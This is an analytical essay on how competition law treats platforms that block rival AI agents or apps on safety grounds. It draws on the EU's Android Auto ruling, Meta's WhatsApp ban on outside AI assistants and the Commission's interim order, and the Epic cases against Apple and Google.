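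EU courts have been wary of dominant companies that enforce safety on their own. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to keep other companies' nails out of its guns, saying those nails were dangerous. In 1991 the court now called the General Court ruled that a dominant company should not itself eliminate products that it considers, rightly or wrongly, to be dangerous or inferior. That is the job of public authorities, and Hilti had not asked them to act. The comparison with agents is imperfect, because a shop that blocks an agent keeps it off only the shop's own systems, and the agent can still work elsewhere. A platform therefore seems to have a stronger case when it blocks an agent to protect its own servers than when it does so to protect customers from an agent they chose.

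The courts have also dealt with a refusal to connect another company's software. In September 2018 the Italian energy company Enel asked Google to make its JuicePass app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Drivers use JuicePass to find and book charging stations. Google replied that it had templates only for media and messaging apps. When Enel insisted, Google cited security and the cost of making a new template, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). Enel complained to the Italian competition authority in February 2019, and Google published a template for experimental versions of charging apps in October 2020. The authority fined Google more than €102 million.

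Google challenged the fine, and an Italian court referred the legal questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the court held that a dominant company may refuse a connection that would compromise the security or integrity of its platform, or that is technically impossible. The company may not refuse merely because it has no template for the connection. If neither exception applies, it has to build one within a reasonable time, and it may charge a fair price. The court's adviser had suggested reading such justifications narrowly. The judges declined to do so, as Paul, Weiss point out, but they required the company to produce the evidence.

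This rule covers platforms that a company built for others to use. If the company built something solely for itself, the authority has to meet a stricter test. It must show that the rival can't compete without access and that the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that rival. Android's Computer Control, which Google had reserved for its own services, might have fallen under that test. The Commission doesn't have to argue this point under the DMA, because the DMA's duties don't depend on proof of an abuse.

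### Whether motive should count

Many lawyers and economists think that courts should judge a block by its effects and leave motive out of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition law exists to protect consumers and the competitive process from harm.
2. A given block does the same harm and the same good whatever the managers had in mind when they imposed it.
3. Motive is therefore no part of what makes a block harmful.
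4. A company's motive is also hard to establish, and sometimes there may be no single motive to find.
5. A court that relies on motive will therefore strike down some useful blocks because of an ugly email and let some harmful ones stand because their authors were sincere.

The fourth step is stronger than it may look. In a large shop, the fraud team may support the block because it wants fewer disputed payments, while the advertising team supports it because it wants people to keep scrolling past sponsored listings. There may be no fact about which of these motives the shop acted on. Nearly every company also wants to beat its rivals and has staff who write about doing so in warlike terms. If judges gave such messages much weight, they would mostly favor companies that train their employees to word emails carefully.

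The judges in *Microsoft* accepted most of this. They focused on the conduct's effect and considered intent only where it helped them understand the likely effect.

That exception matters a great deal when only the platform holds the data. The argument for ignoring motive depends on a court being able to see the effects, but outsiders often can't check how many agent orders ended in fraud, or whether the platform ever counted them. What people inside the company did and wrote is then evidence about the risk itself. A platform that had found a serious danger would normally have measured it, discussed it and acted on it consistently. If it did none of those things, the danger was probably smaller than it now claims.

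The EU courts reasoned this way about the drug company AstraZeneca, which had withdrawn the marketing authorisations for its ulcer medicine in some countries, making it harder for cheaper copies to enter. The company said it withdrew them because of the burden of monitoring the medicine's side effects. According to the European Commission, the General Court found this explanation not credible, partly because no internal document supported it and partly because the company had behaved differently in different countries. The judges could see that nobody seemed to have worried about the burden at the time, without having to find out what AstraZeneca's managers wanted.

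Google's change of reasons over Android Auto is weaker evidence of the same kind. Companies that make up a reason often change it under pressure. But the first answer may have come from someone who checked the list of templates, and the second from engineers who had thought about what a driver should be able to do on a car's screen. The template Google published two years after Enel's request shows that a connection was feasible by then, but it is weaker evidence that one was feasible in 2018.

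Evidence of motive should count for more when outsiders can't check the safety claim themselves. They can test for prompt injection, so an embarrassing email about Perplexity or Meta would add little to a dispute about that. But only the shop and perhaps its payment company know its refund and fraud rates, so signs that the shop never looked at them before the block would be quite damaging to its claim. Once the shop has produced reliable figures, its motive should matter less again, because an executive's delight at shutting out a rival doesn't change the amount of fraud.

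Under the EU's burden of proof, a platform has to produce its figures or lose, so an authority can judge them directly and spend less time on emails. But detailed figures on fraud detection could help fraudsters, so the platform would want to show them to the authority in confidence, and the agent maker would have trouble contesting numbers it hasn't seen.

### Which mistake is worse

Courts will get some of these cases wrong. They may force open a platform that had good reason to close, or they may accept a false safety reason and leave a rival shut out. Putting a heavier burden of proof on the platform makes the first mistake more common and the second less common, so any rule about proof reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse.

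The view that wrongly condemning a company is worse than wrongly clearing it has a long history in US antitrust. In 1984 Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor and later a federal judge, argued that a monopoly a court wrongly tolerates tends to wear away because its high prices attract competitors, while a mistaken ruling against a company binds other companies until a court overturns it. Justice Antonin Scalia made a related complaint in his *Kodak* dissent. He argued that every manufacturer of durable goods with distinctive parts has the power the majority found suspicious, so he expected the ruling to "release a torrent of litigation" and do competition more harm than good.

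Critics of the EU's approach have similar worries. Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2024), in *The European Commission's Draft Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses*, objected that the draft seemed to reverse the burden of proof by presuming that certain practices were harmful. The Commission softened these presumptions in the final version, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026). Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, still thinks the Commission has considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. The law firm Freshfields adds that the text emphasizes the case law that makes enforcement easier. The Commission accepts part of the concern, since its stricter test for things a company built for its own use is meant to preserve the incentive to build them.

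In 2015 Jonathan Baker, a US law professor, replied to Easterbrook that new competitors often don't arrive to correct a monopoly. The European Commission says digital markets are especially prone to this because a service that gains users becomes more attractive to others, so a temporary lead can become permanent. The majority in *Kodak* explicitly weighed the two mistakes and decided that the case should go to trial. By then, according to the repair firms' evidence, many of them had gone out of business.

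Much of the case for caution comes from disputes about low prices. US courts have said that wrongly punishing a price cut is especially harmful because it takes away something customers want. The *Kodak* majority thought this reasoning carried less weight for a policy that removed customers' options. The same seems true of blocking an agent, which does little for users unless the safety claim is true.

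Wrongly opening a platform therefore mainly threatens security, and the size of the threat depends on what the agent can reach. A bad shopping agent mostly loses people money, which refunds can restore, and the shop can cut it off when it sees fraud rise. A bad messaging agent, however, may expose other people's private messages, and a court cannot reverse that exposure.

Wrongful exclusion usually does its harm more slowly, and the harm depends on who is shut out. Meta will survive losing access to Amazon, but a start-up whose only product is an agent may fail before its lawsuit ends. In Enel's case, the Court of Justice ruled more than six years after Enel first wrote to Google. For shopping, blocking agents on weak evidence looks like the worse mistake, as long as the platform can still cut off an individual agent that misbehaves. For private messages, wrongly letting agents in is probably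 worse.

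## Equal treatment and the WhatsApp case

The equal-treatment test is whether a platform holds its own agent to the rule it applies to other companies' agents. Outsiders can usually see how a platform treats its own agent, but they can rarely see its fraud figures or its managers' emails. To apply the test, they can list the software that creates the risk the platform cites, then check whether the platform restricts all of it or only the products that compete with its own. For example, if a shop blocks outside agents because they may obey instructions hidden in product reviews, but its own agent reads the same reviews, the shop needs to explain why its own agent is allowed.

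The list should also include outsiders who don't compete with the platform. Kodak's worry about bad repairs was less believable because it still sold parts to customers who repaired their own copiers.

A platform can fail the equal-treatment test and still be right about the danger, since a shop that sells its own agent may have a real fraud problem. A platform can also pass without a good reason. One that earns its money from advertising might ban every agent, including a minor one of its own, and still profit from the ban. Some rules also apply to every agent but burden only rivals. If a messaging platform charges every assistant five cents a message, a rival loses five cents, while the platform's own assistant moves five cents between two of the company's accounts.

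### When unequal treatment is innocent

A platform can read its own agent's code, test it before release, log everything it does and switch it off within minutes. It can't do most of this with an agent that another company runs. So it may reasonably ask outsiders for things it doesn't ask of its own team, such as an independent security audit, which would give it the kind of information about their agents that it already has about its own.

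A platform can inspect its own agent, but how far that justifies treating outside agents differently depends on the risk. Inspection helps a lot with the handling of personal data, because a platform knows where its own agent stores passwords but can only guess where another company's agent does. It helps less with prompt injection, because nobody can tell from the code whether an AI model will obey a hidden instruction. It hardly helps with server load, because a message takes up about the same capacity whichever agent sent it, unless the platform has built a more efficient connection for its own agent.

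A platform's justification also has to fit the restriction. If its concern is that it can't see inside an outside agent, the obvious response is to ask the agent's maker for evidence. The argument that a platform knows its own agent better does little to justify refusing all outside agents without ever saying what evidence would be enough.

### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rival assistants

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, has an official interface called the WhatsApp Business API, which companies use to connect their own systems to the app and exchange messages with customers. From 2023 or earlier, some companies used it to offer general-purpose AI assistants, which are chatbots such as ChatGPT that help with almost anything. Many of these mainly answer questions, but others are agents that can act for the user. For example, Poke, from the start-up The Interaction Company of California, connects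 to a user's email and calendar and can reschedule a meeting or book a trip in response to a text.

A user reached one of these assistants by adding it as a contact and writing to it. The assistant received what the user sent it, not the user's chats with other people, so it was much less likely to copy a friend's private messages than an agent that operates the whole app. Poke's access to email creates other risks, but removing Poke from WhatsApp does little to reduce them.

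The Italian competition authority, AGCM (2025), found that since 2022 Meta had promoted conversations with AI chatbots as the future of WhatsApp. At first, chatbot makers paid Meta for these conversations. The Spanish company Elcano, which makes an assistant called Luzia, told AGCM that it paid Meta about $5,000 a month in the first months after its 2023 launch and more than $1 million little more than a year later. From 1 November 2024, Meta made service messages free for all businesses, expressly including AI-driven conversations. ChatGPT became available on WhatsApp the next month. In March 2025, Meta built its own assistant, Meta AI, into the app, where it has a permanent icon and a place in the search bar.

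On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the API's terms to bar companies that develop AI from using it to offer an assistant when the AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary)" function. Meta alone would decide which functions were primary. The ban applied to newcomers at once and to assistants already on WhatsApp from 15 January 2026. Meta AI stayed on WhatsApp, and businesses could still use AI to serve their own customers, for example to take restaurant orders.

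Some of the excluded companies proposed milder solutions. OpenAI offered to contribute money and staff towards running the infrastructure, and Elcano asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message. According to AGCM, neither proposal succeeded.

### The orders to reopen it

AGCM was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in November 2025 it extended the case to the new terms. In late December it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy during the investigation (AGCM, *A576*, 2025). *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Brazil's competition authority opened its own investigation and secured an exemption that let users there keep using other assistants. Kirkwood also notes that national authorities face a lower threshold for interim orders than the European Commission does, which helps explain why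 they moved faster.

In the rest of the EU, the ban took effect on 15 January 2026 as planned. The Commission had opened an investigation in December, and on 9 February it told Meta that it was considering a temporary order. On 4 March, Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee. According to the timeline in Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission replied on 15 April that the fee had the same effect as the ban and extended its investigation to Italy.

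On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to let competing AI assistants back into WhatsApp within five working days, free of charge and on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. The Commission acted before reaching a final decision because it feared that small companies, which can still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants, would no longer be able to by then (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first, according to competition commissioner Teresa Ribera (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). After the five days had passed, the law firm Steptoe wrote in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that it had seen no public confirmation that Meta had complied.

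The Commission has not found that Meta broke the law. For a temporary order, it has to show that there appears "at first sight" to be an infringement and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. Its preliminary conclusion is that WhatsApp is dominant among consumer messaging apps in Europe and that Meta has abused that position, but it must still prove both to the full standard before it can find an infringement.

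Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. An appeal doesn't suspend the order by itself, but the court can. It suspended a temporary order that the Commission imposed on the data company IMS Health in 2001. According to Steptoe, the court found the Commission's legal assessment seriously open to doubt and the harm not irreparable, and the Commission eventually withdrew the order. The Commission has used its present power to issue such orders only once before, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019, so there is little recent case law for predicting the outcome.

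### Meta's defence

The Commission published the full decision in case AT.41034 on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need access to WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

Of the three arguments, only the one from technical pressure, a claim about server load, resembles a safety ground. Elcano told AGCM that it found this argument hard to understand because conversations with a chatbot did not seem to differ in kind from other conversations on WhatsApp. Elcano stands to gain from this objection, but usage figures support it. In November 2025, between 500,000 and a million people a day in Italy used Meta AI on WhatsApp, while fewer than 500,000 used ChatGPT there. If conversations with an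 assistant strain WhatsApp's servers, Meta's own assistant was probably causing more of the strain than ChatGPT.

Meta might have an innocent reason for the unequal treatment. Meta AI doesn't use the Business API, so a bottleneck in the API would affect only the outside assistants, and Meta could show this with figures for the API's traffic. But a bottleneck is a reason to enlarge the API or limit each assistant's traffic, and the ban also removed assistants with few users. Ribera pointed out that the order required no new engineering, since Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January.

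Meta also says that the Commission "incorrectly assumes the WhatsApp Business API is a key distribution channel" for chatbots, as Kirkwood reports. Meta has a point about the largest companies. Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude have done well without ever being on WhatsApp. But OpenAI reported 50 million ChatGPT users on WhatsApp, and told AGCM that most of them had never used ChatGPT before. Only a small fraction moved to OpenAI's own app when the company encouraged them to.

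Small companies seem to depend more on WhatsApp. In 2024 Elcano tried to move Luzia's users to its own app, and monthly users fell by 50 to 60%. Poke exists only inside messaging apps. These figures come from the complainants, but Meta's management made a similar point to investors in April 2025, when it said that people used Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any other Meta app.

Meta's public reply to the June order was about money. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta complained the Commission had let OpenAI and other very large companies use "the paid-for WhatsApp Business product for free", at the expense of European businesses that pay. But Meta had made these messages free in 2024, so the order restored Meta's own price. Interaction also says that Meta earns money from Poke's conversations because they count as paid messages.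 Still, it seems odd to require Meta to serve OpenAI for free for up to three years when OpenAI had offered to share the costs. The best explanation is that a temporary order is meant to preserve the earlier situation, and setting a fair price would have required a separate investigation.

### What Android Auto allows a platform to refuse

In its ruling on Enel's charging app and Android Auto, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted security, integrity and technical impossibility as grounds for refusing a connection. A dominant company needs such a ground only if its refusal would otherwise be an abuse. For a platform built for others to use, a refusal would be an abuse if the connection would make the outside app more attractive to consumers and refusing it hinders competition. A refusal can hinder competition even if the excluded company stayed in the market and grew. A company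 that has no such ground may still ask for payment that reflects the actual cost of the connection and the company's right to benefit from its platform.

A general dislike of a type of app isn't enough to justify a refusal, because the danger has to come from the connection. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), failing to answer a request may itself suggest that the refusal has no objective justification. That could matter for agent makers, who often get a pop-up or silence instead of a reason.

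Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that the Android Auto judgment plainly covers WhatsApp, because Meta built the Business API for other companies to use. Meta's best reply is probably that it built the API for businesses to talk to their customers, and that opening it to airlines and restaurants doesn't open it to ChatGPT. But Google could have made a similar argument, since Android Auto was open to media and messaging apps but not to charging apps, and the court still treated it as a platform for outsiders. Meta had also advertised the use it later banned.

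If the judgment does apply, Meta's claim that WhatsApp is not a key channel is much weaker, because the Commission needs to show only that access makes rival assistants more attractive and that the ban hinders competition. Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend on whether access is "genuinely indispensable". That is the stricter test, meant for platforms that a company built for its own use, and it is hard to square with Steptoe's observation that abuse is easier to prove when a company withdraws access it had already granted. Which test applies remains an open question, and the courts may well end up deciding it.

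Technical impossibility looks like a hopeless argument for Meta, because assistants had worked on WhatsApp for more than two years. Security and integrity is a little more promising. Traffic that is harmless from one assistant could threaten the service when dozens arrive with tens of millions of users, and a platform shouldn't have to wait for a crash before it acts. But a platform can usually handle extra traffic by adding servers, and the judgment addresses that cost by letting the platform charge. Only a load that the platform could not handle at a reasonable price would justify a refusal.

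### What the details of the ban suggest

Nobody outside Meta knows for certain why it imposed the ban, but several details of the case offer clues, and people judging other blocks can look for the same details.

Meta encouraged AI assistants on WhatsApp for about three years, then banned them seven months after launching its own competing assistant there. Ribera drew the natural conclusion that Meta seemed to be using WhatsApp's reach to favour Meta AI. The dates also fit a more innocent explanation. Messages became free in November 2024 and ChatGPT arrived in December, so traffic may have risen sharply in 2025 for reasons unrelated to Meta AI. Timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but Meta has monthly message counts that could. If the load began to climb steeply well before October 2025, and engineers complained about it, the innocent explanation would become much more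 plausible.

Meta's rule depended on whether AI was the main thing a bot offered, whereas a rule meant to protect servers would normally depend on the number of messages. A delivery company's bot could go on answering millions of customers, while a new assistant with a thousand users had to leave. Meta could count messages directly, so it didn't need to estimate load from the type of bot, even though people may chat for longer with an assistant than with a delivery company. The rule fits a concern about competition much better than one about load, since ChatGPT competes with Meta AI and a restaurant's ordering bot doesn't. This seems to me the strongest evidence in the case, and it is easy to collect because a platform's terms are usually public.

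Meta defended the ban partly on technical grounds, then offered to lift it for a fee. A fee would not immediately add server capacity, so the offer suggests that WhatsApp could handle the traffic all along and that the real issue was who should pay for it, which is a fair question but not a safety one.

There are two reasons to be cautious about treating Meta's fee as an admission. First, charging is an ordinary way to ration something scarce, so a company with a real capacity problem might also choose a fee. Second, Meta offered the fee after the Commission had threatened it with an order, and people often offer compromises that they don't think they owe. If regulators treat each compromise as a confession, platforms will stop offering them.

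The size of the fee is more informative than its existence. Luzia grew quickly in 2023 and 2024 while Elcano was paying Meta for its conversations, so a fee need not drive assistants out. Ribera said the new fee was too high for competitors to sustain but gave no figure. An outsider who had the figure could compare it with what Meta charges other businesses for similar messages, what Elcano paid before November 2024, and what a message costs Meta to deliver. A fee near those amounts would support Meta's complaint about free riders, while one many times higher would have kept competitors out as the ban did, without affecting Meta AI.

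## Security and privacy defences in app-store cases

Meta's technical reasons for closing WhatsApp to outside AI agents have so far been examined only in a temporary order. Similar defences in app-store cases have gone through full trials, with executives testifying under oath and judges reading the companies' internal messages. Apple and Google also resemble the platforms that now block agents, because they decide what software can run on other people's phones, sell competing products, and say their control keeps users safe.

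### Apple's control of app distribution

In the United States, iPhone owners can install ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store. Apple has also required apps that sell digital goods, such as outfits in a game, to use its payment system, and it normally keeps 30% of the price. Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite and runs its own game store on PCs, sued over both rules in 2020. Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), a court filing, reproduces the main rulings.

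Apple defended its rules on safety grounds, saying its staff check every app for malware, fraud and misuse of personal data before anyone can install it. Under US law, Epic first had to show harm to competition, which it did, partly because the App Store's profit margins had exceeded 75% for years. But the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted in 2021 that security and privacy were real reasons for Apple's rules, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2023. In surveys, between 50% and 62% of iPhone users had said security and privacy were important in choosing a device. Epic's chief executive testified that he had bought an iPhone partly for that reason.

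On appeal Epic argued that security is a social good and that courts should disregard it in antitrust cases. It relied on a 1978 case in which an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court had rejected that defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was dangerous. The appeals judges thought Apple's case was different because the engineers had agreed not to compete on price, whereas Apple was competing with Android by offering a more closed phone. Customers who wanted a more open phone could buy an Android one.

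Epic also had to show that a less restrictive measure would work, and it pointed to notarisation, the system Apple uses on Macs. A Mac developer can send an app to Apple for an automatic malware scan and then distribute it anywhere, while an app that skips the scan carries a warning. The judges found that a scan alone would not protect iPhone users about as well as the existing rules, because it leaves out the human reviewer. A reviewer can notice that an app does not match its description, or that a tic-tac-toe game is asking for access to the camera and the user's health data. Epic's security expert had not considered fraud and conceded that doing so might change his view of human review.

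The judges then considered notarisation with human review added. They said it would clearly protect users about as well, since it kept all of Apple's checks and changed only where people could download the app. Epic lost on this version, and Apple kept its exclusive store, because Epic had not explained how Apple would collect payment for the technology that developers use. Although the courts believed Apple's safety reason, the case is therefore weaker support for closed platforms than it looks.

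The security argument for Apple's payment system was even weaker. The trial judge accepted it but also found that Apple had not shown that its payment process differed from other companies'. The appeals judges said these findings were hard to reconcile, and upheld the rule on the payment question instead.

The appeals judges also held that a court can accept a company's stated reason only in part. The trial judge had accepted that Apple wanted payment for its technology, but not that this explained a rate of 30%. A court could similarly believe that a shop fears prompt injection but doubt that this fear explains a ban on agents that only compare prices.

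### The warning screen and the link rules

Epic did win on one point, Apple's rule against apps telling users they could buy the same thing for less on the developer's website. Gonzalez Rogers held that the rule broke California's unfair competition law and ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying. In January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Apple published new rules the same day. Developers could include a link, but it had to be plain text, on a page separate from the app's own shop. Users who tapped it saw a full-screen warning, and Apple took 27% of what they bought on the linked site over the next seven days.

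Apple said that the design rules protected security and privacy. After a first hearing in May 2024, the judge suspected that Apple had come up with this justification for use in the lawsuit. She ordered Apple to hand over every document about its decision on the rules, and Apple withdrew or lost most of its claims that the documents were confidential legal advice. A second hearing followed in February 2025.

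The judge examined Apple's reasons one at a time. Phil Schiller, the executive who oversaw the App Store, had testified that a link beside Apple's own purchase button would expose users to more fraud. But Apple approved each link in advance, a link is equally safe on any page, and no document from the time mentioned the risk. The judge ruled that "confusion is not a security risk," rejecting the remaining concern that users might not know which button belonged to Apple.

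Apple had also banned purchase links that carry information about the user, so customers had to sign in again on the developer's site. It said such links could pass on personal data without the user's knowledge. That concern is reasonable for links in general, but Apple allowed links of this kind in apps for every other purpose.

Apple's designers drafted three versions of the warning screen, each more severe than the last. Apple chose the strongest, which covered the whole screen every time a user tapped a link. In November 2021 one designer recommended the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". A colleague suggested showing the developer's name instead of the app's to make the screen "even worse", and Apple did so. The first designer later testified that "scary" is a term of art for text that catches the user's attention, but the judge did not believe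 him. She also noted that Apple required no warning when an app sent customers elsewhere to pay for physical goods.

Some of the evidence favours Apple. In January 2022, while reviewing a similar screen for the Netherlands and Japan, Schiller wrote that Apple could not verify that anything on the web was private and secure. He raised this privacy concern two years before the US rules appeared, and he later argued inside Apple against charging the commission. In June 2023 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, asked for the US screen to mention privacy and security. His staff added a sentence saying, accurately, that Apple isn't responsible for purchases on other companies' websites.

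A true warning can still be designed to drive customers away, and Apple's financial models suggest that this one was. Its staff had estimated how many customers would give up at each extra step, and the point at which developers would lose more from these dropouts than they saved on commission. A team that only wanted to protect users would have had little use for that break-even point. By the May 2024 hearing, 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

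On 30 April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt, found that its security reasons were a pretext and referred it for a criminal investigation. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. It saw no clear error in the finding of pretext, but called Apple's privacy argument irrelevant to contempt because Apple had to obey the order whatever its reasons. The appeals judges also compared the 27% commission to Maryland's attempt, two centuries ago, to tax a national bank it could not ban. Processing a payment elsewhere cost developers more than the 3% they saved, so no rational developer would have offered the links.

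The judges left Apple some control. It may show users a neutral message that they are leaving the app, and it may stop developers from making their buttons more prominent than Apple's. It may also charge some commission, but the trial court has to set the amount. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15%, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. Epic has since accused Apple of withholding documents about how it chose its proposed rates (Tsai 2026, *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee*).

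The contempt ruling may not survive in full. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to review it on a single legal question (iClarified, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*). Apple says a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). In an earlier filing, Apple (2026) argued that contempt requires clear notice of the exact conduct an order prohibits. Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft support the ruling (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The Court will hear the case on 11 January 2027.

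The appeals court held that Apple's rules on buttons and wording broke the letter of the order, but it assumed without deciding that the warning screen broke only its spirit. So if Apple wins, the contempt finding about the screen may be overturned. That ruling would be about how clearly judges must write their orders, and it would not make Apple's security reasons more believable.

Companies that want to challenge a block on their agents will seldom get documents like these. Epic got them more than four years after it sued, through orders from a judge who thought Apple had misled her. But some of the best evidence was public from the start. Apple's January 2024 rules required a warning for digital goods but not for physical ones, and banned things in purchase links that they allowed in other links. The internal messages mainly showed that these inconsistencies were deliberate.

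### Google's defence before a jury

Epic sued Google on the same day it sued Apple. Android had always allowed people to install apps from outside Google's Play Store, but they had to change a setting and click through warnings about harmful software. Google defended these steps as protection against malware. Epic replied that they scared people away from legitimate apps, and that Google had also made deals with phone makers and large game developers to keep them from supporting rival stores.

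In December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google had broken antitrust law, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. The jury didn't explain its reasoning, so we don't know whether it disbelieved the security reason or thought the harm outweighed it. The deals probably hurt Google's defence, because paying a game developer to stay with the Play Store doesn't protect users from malware. Google had also let employees' chat messages delete automatically after it had a duty to keep them, and the judge told jurors they could assume the missing messages would have hurt its case.

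The difference between Apple's closed platform and Google's open one only partly explains why Apple won and Google lost. A company that has promised openness creates rivals it can then exclude, as Meta did on WhatsApp. But a judge decided Apple's case and a jury decided Google's, on different evidence, and Apple's case had no equivalent of Google's side deals. The two outcomes therefore don't establish that the law rewards the more restrictive company.

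In October 2024 the trial judge in Epic's case against Google ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside the Play Store for three years and to give them access to its catalogue of apps. Google objected that this would expose users to malware. The judge let it screen the rival stores and their apps, if its checks were comparable to the Play Store's, and charge a fee based on its costs. If anyone challenged a check, Google had to prove that it was strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. Google bore this burden after losing its case, whereas in the case against Apple, Epic had to prove that a workable alternative existed.

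The Supreme Court declined to suspend the order in October 2025. The following month, Epic and Google asked the judge to replace much of it with terms they had agreed on. The rule about comparable checks would still be a sensible starting point for agents, since it lets a platform protect itself using only precautions it already considers worthwhile.

In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, Scott Morton (2026) cites Google's conduct around app stores as an example of a platform making alternatives technically available but practically useless. She connects this to the European Commission's draft rules for AI assistants on Android, which would not let Google ask users for more consent for a rival assistant than for its own.

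### Privacy rules that burden rivals

Apple introduced Screen Time, a tool for limiting phone use, in September 2018. In April 2019 the *New York Times* reported that over the previous year Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps. Apple replied that several of them used mobile device management, which employers use to control company phones. This technology can give an app's maker access to a child's location, email and browsing history, a real risk that children can't meaningfully consent to.

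Timing was the weak point in Apple's privacy defence, because some of these apps had used the technology for years with Apple's approval. In June 2019, after press coverage and complaints from developers, Apple changed its rules to allow the technology in parental-control apps again if their makers did not sell or disclose the data to others. Apple had thus found a less restrictive measure within weeks, although it relied on developers keeping their word. In 2021 Apple also let developers build such apps on Screen Time's own functions, which exposes less of the child's data.

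In 2020, the Russian competition authority found, after a complaint by the security company Kaspersky, that Apple had abused its dominance. In the United States, a congressional committee obtained internal emails in which Apple's communications staff proposed presenting the removals as a matter of children's privacy rather than competition. The emails were written after the press report, so they show how Apple defended the decision but are weak evidence of why it made it, since companies prepare public answers whether their reasons are good or bad.

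European authorities have looked much more closely at Apple's tracking prompt. Since April 2021, apps have had to use a standard Apple window to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, usually to target advertising. Advertising companies complained that the prompt hurt their business but not Apple's. In March 2021 the French competition authority refused to suspend the prompt before launch, partly on the grounds that a platform is entitled to set privacy rules for its users.

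Four years later the same authority fined Apple €150 million. It still accepted the privacy aim but found the design neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's consent window did not meet the requirements of French data protection law, so publishers also had to show their own. As a result, users had to agree to tracking twice but could refuse it once. For a time Apple did not ask for consent before using data from its own apps for its own personalised advertising, and it later asked in a single window. The French data protection regulator had suggested modest changes that would have kept the protection and removed much of the repetition.

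The Italian competition authority reached a similar result in December 2025 and fined Apple about €98 million. It found that Apple had imposed the terms on its own, that they harmed developers and advertisers, and that they went further than privacy required. Apple said it would appeal.

Apple's best reply is that its own apps don't follow people across other companies' services, so they pose a smaller risk and need a milder consent prompt. That is a fair point about tracking, but it doesn't explain why agreeing should take more effort than refusing. Both authorities could compare the consent windows and count the clicks, so neither needed to decide whether Apple cared about privacy.

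These rulings seem the most useful for cases about agents, because most platforms that block agents will have at least one decent reason. An authority that has to reject that reason as false before it can act will often fail, so it helps if the authority can accept the reason and still object to the design. For example, a shop could legitimately require customers to approve an agent's purchases, but an authority could still object if the shop demanded approval for every page an outside agent opened.

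### Notarisation on the iPhone

The EU's Digital Markets Act required Apple to allow roughly what Epic had failed to win in the United States. Article 6(4) requires a gatekeeper to allow apps and app stores from outside its own store. The gatekeeper may still take measures to protect the integrity of the device or operating system, but they must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

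Since March 2024, iPhone owners in the EU have been able to install apps from other stores. These apps must still pass notarisation, which on the iPhone combines an automatic scan with a human review. Apple says it checks for malware and checks that the app works as described and doesn't expose users to serious fraud. It doesn't apply the App Store's rules on content or business models. This is very close to the system that the US appeals judges in Epic's case thought would protect users as well as the App Store does. Epic couldn't explain how Apple would be paid under that system. In the EU, Apple dealt with this by charging €0.50 for each yearly installation above a million.

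The difficulty with notarisation is that Apple still competes with the apps whose security it checks. In July 2024 Epic said that Apple had twice rejected its new iPhone store because the store's "install" button and a label looked too much like the App Store's. Apple then approved the store but asked Epic to change the design later. A lookalike button doesn't show whether the software is safe. It could conceivably trick users into trusting the wrong store, but that is a problem of confusion, which Gonzalez Rogers would soon distinguish from security.

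In June 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings on Apple's fees, the conditions developers had to meet and the number of steps a user needed to install an outside app. In April 2025 it took the preliminary view that Apple had not shown these to be strictly necessary and proportionate. It has examined Apple's review of apps in a separate preliminary inquiry, so the formal case could end with lower fees and fewer steps while leaving Apple as the only reviewer.

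Someone has to examine the apps, and Apple knows the iPhone best. An independent examiner would have less reason to delay a rival, but it would need access to technical details that Apple has good reason to guard. It would be easier to require Apple to give a written reason for each refusal, based only on danger to users or their phones, and to allow a quick appeal to someone outside the company. Most apps would never need the appeal, and Apple would have to think harder before refusing an app over a button.

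### What malware counts can show

Platforms often defend their control with figures on malware. In Epic's case against Apple, the trial judge found "some evidence" that Macs had more malware than iPhones, and noted a report that Android phones also had more. Macs and Android phones let people install software from more places, but they also differ from iPhones in how tightly the system isolates apps from one another, how quickly they receive updates and who buys them. Comparing the devices therefore can't show how much of the difference in malware comes from app review.

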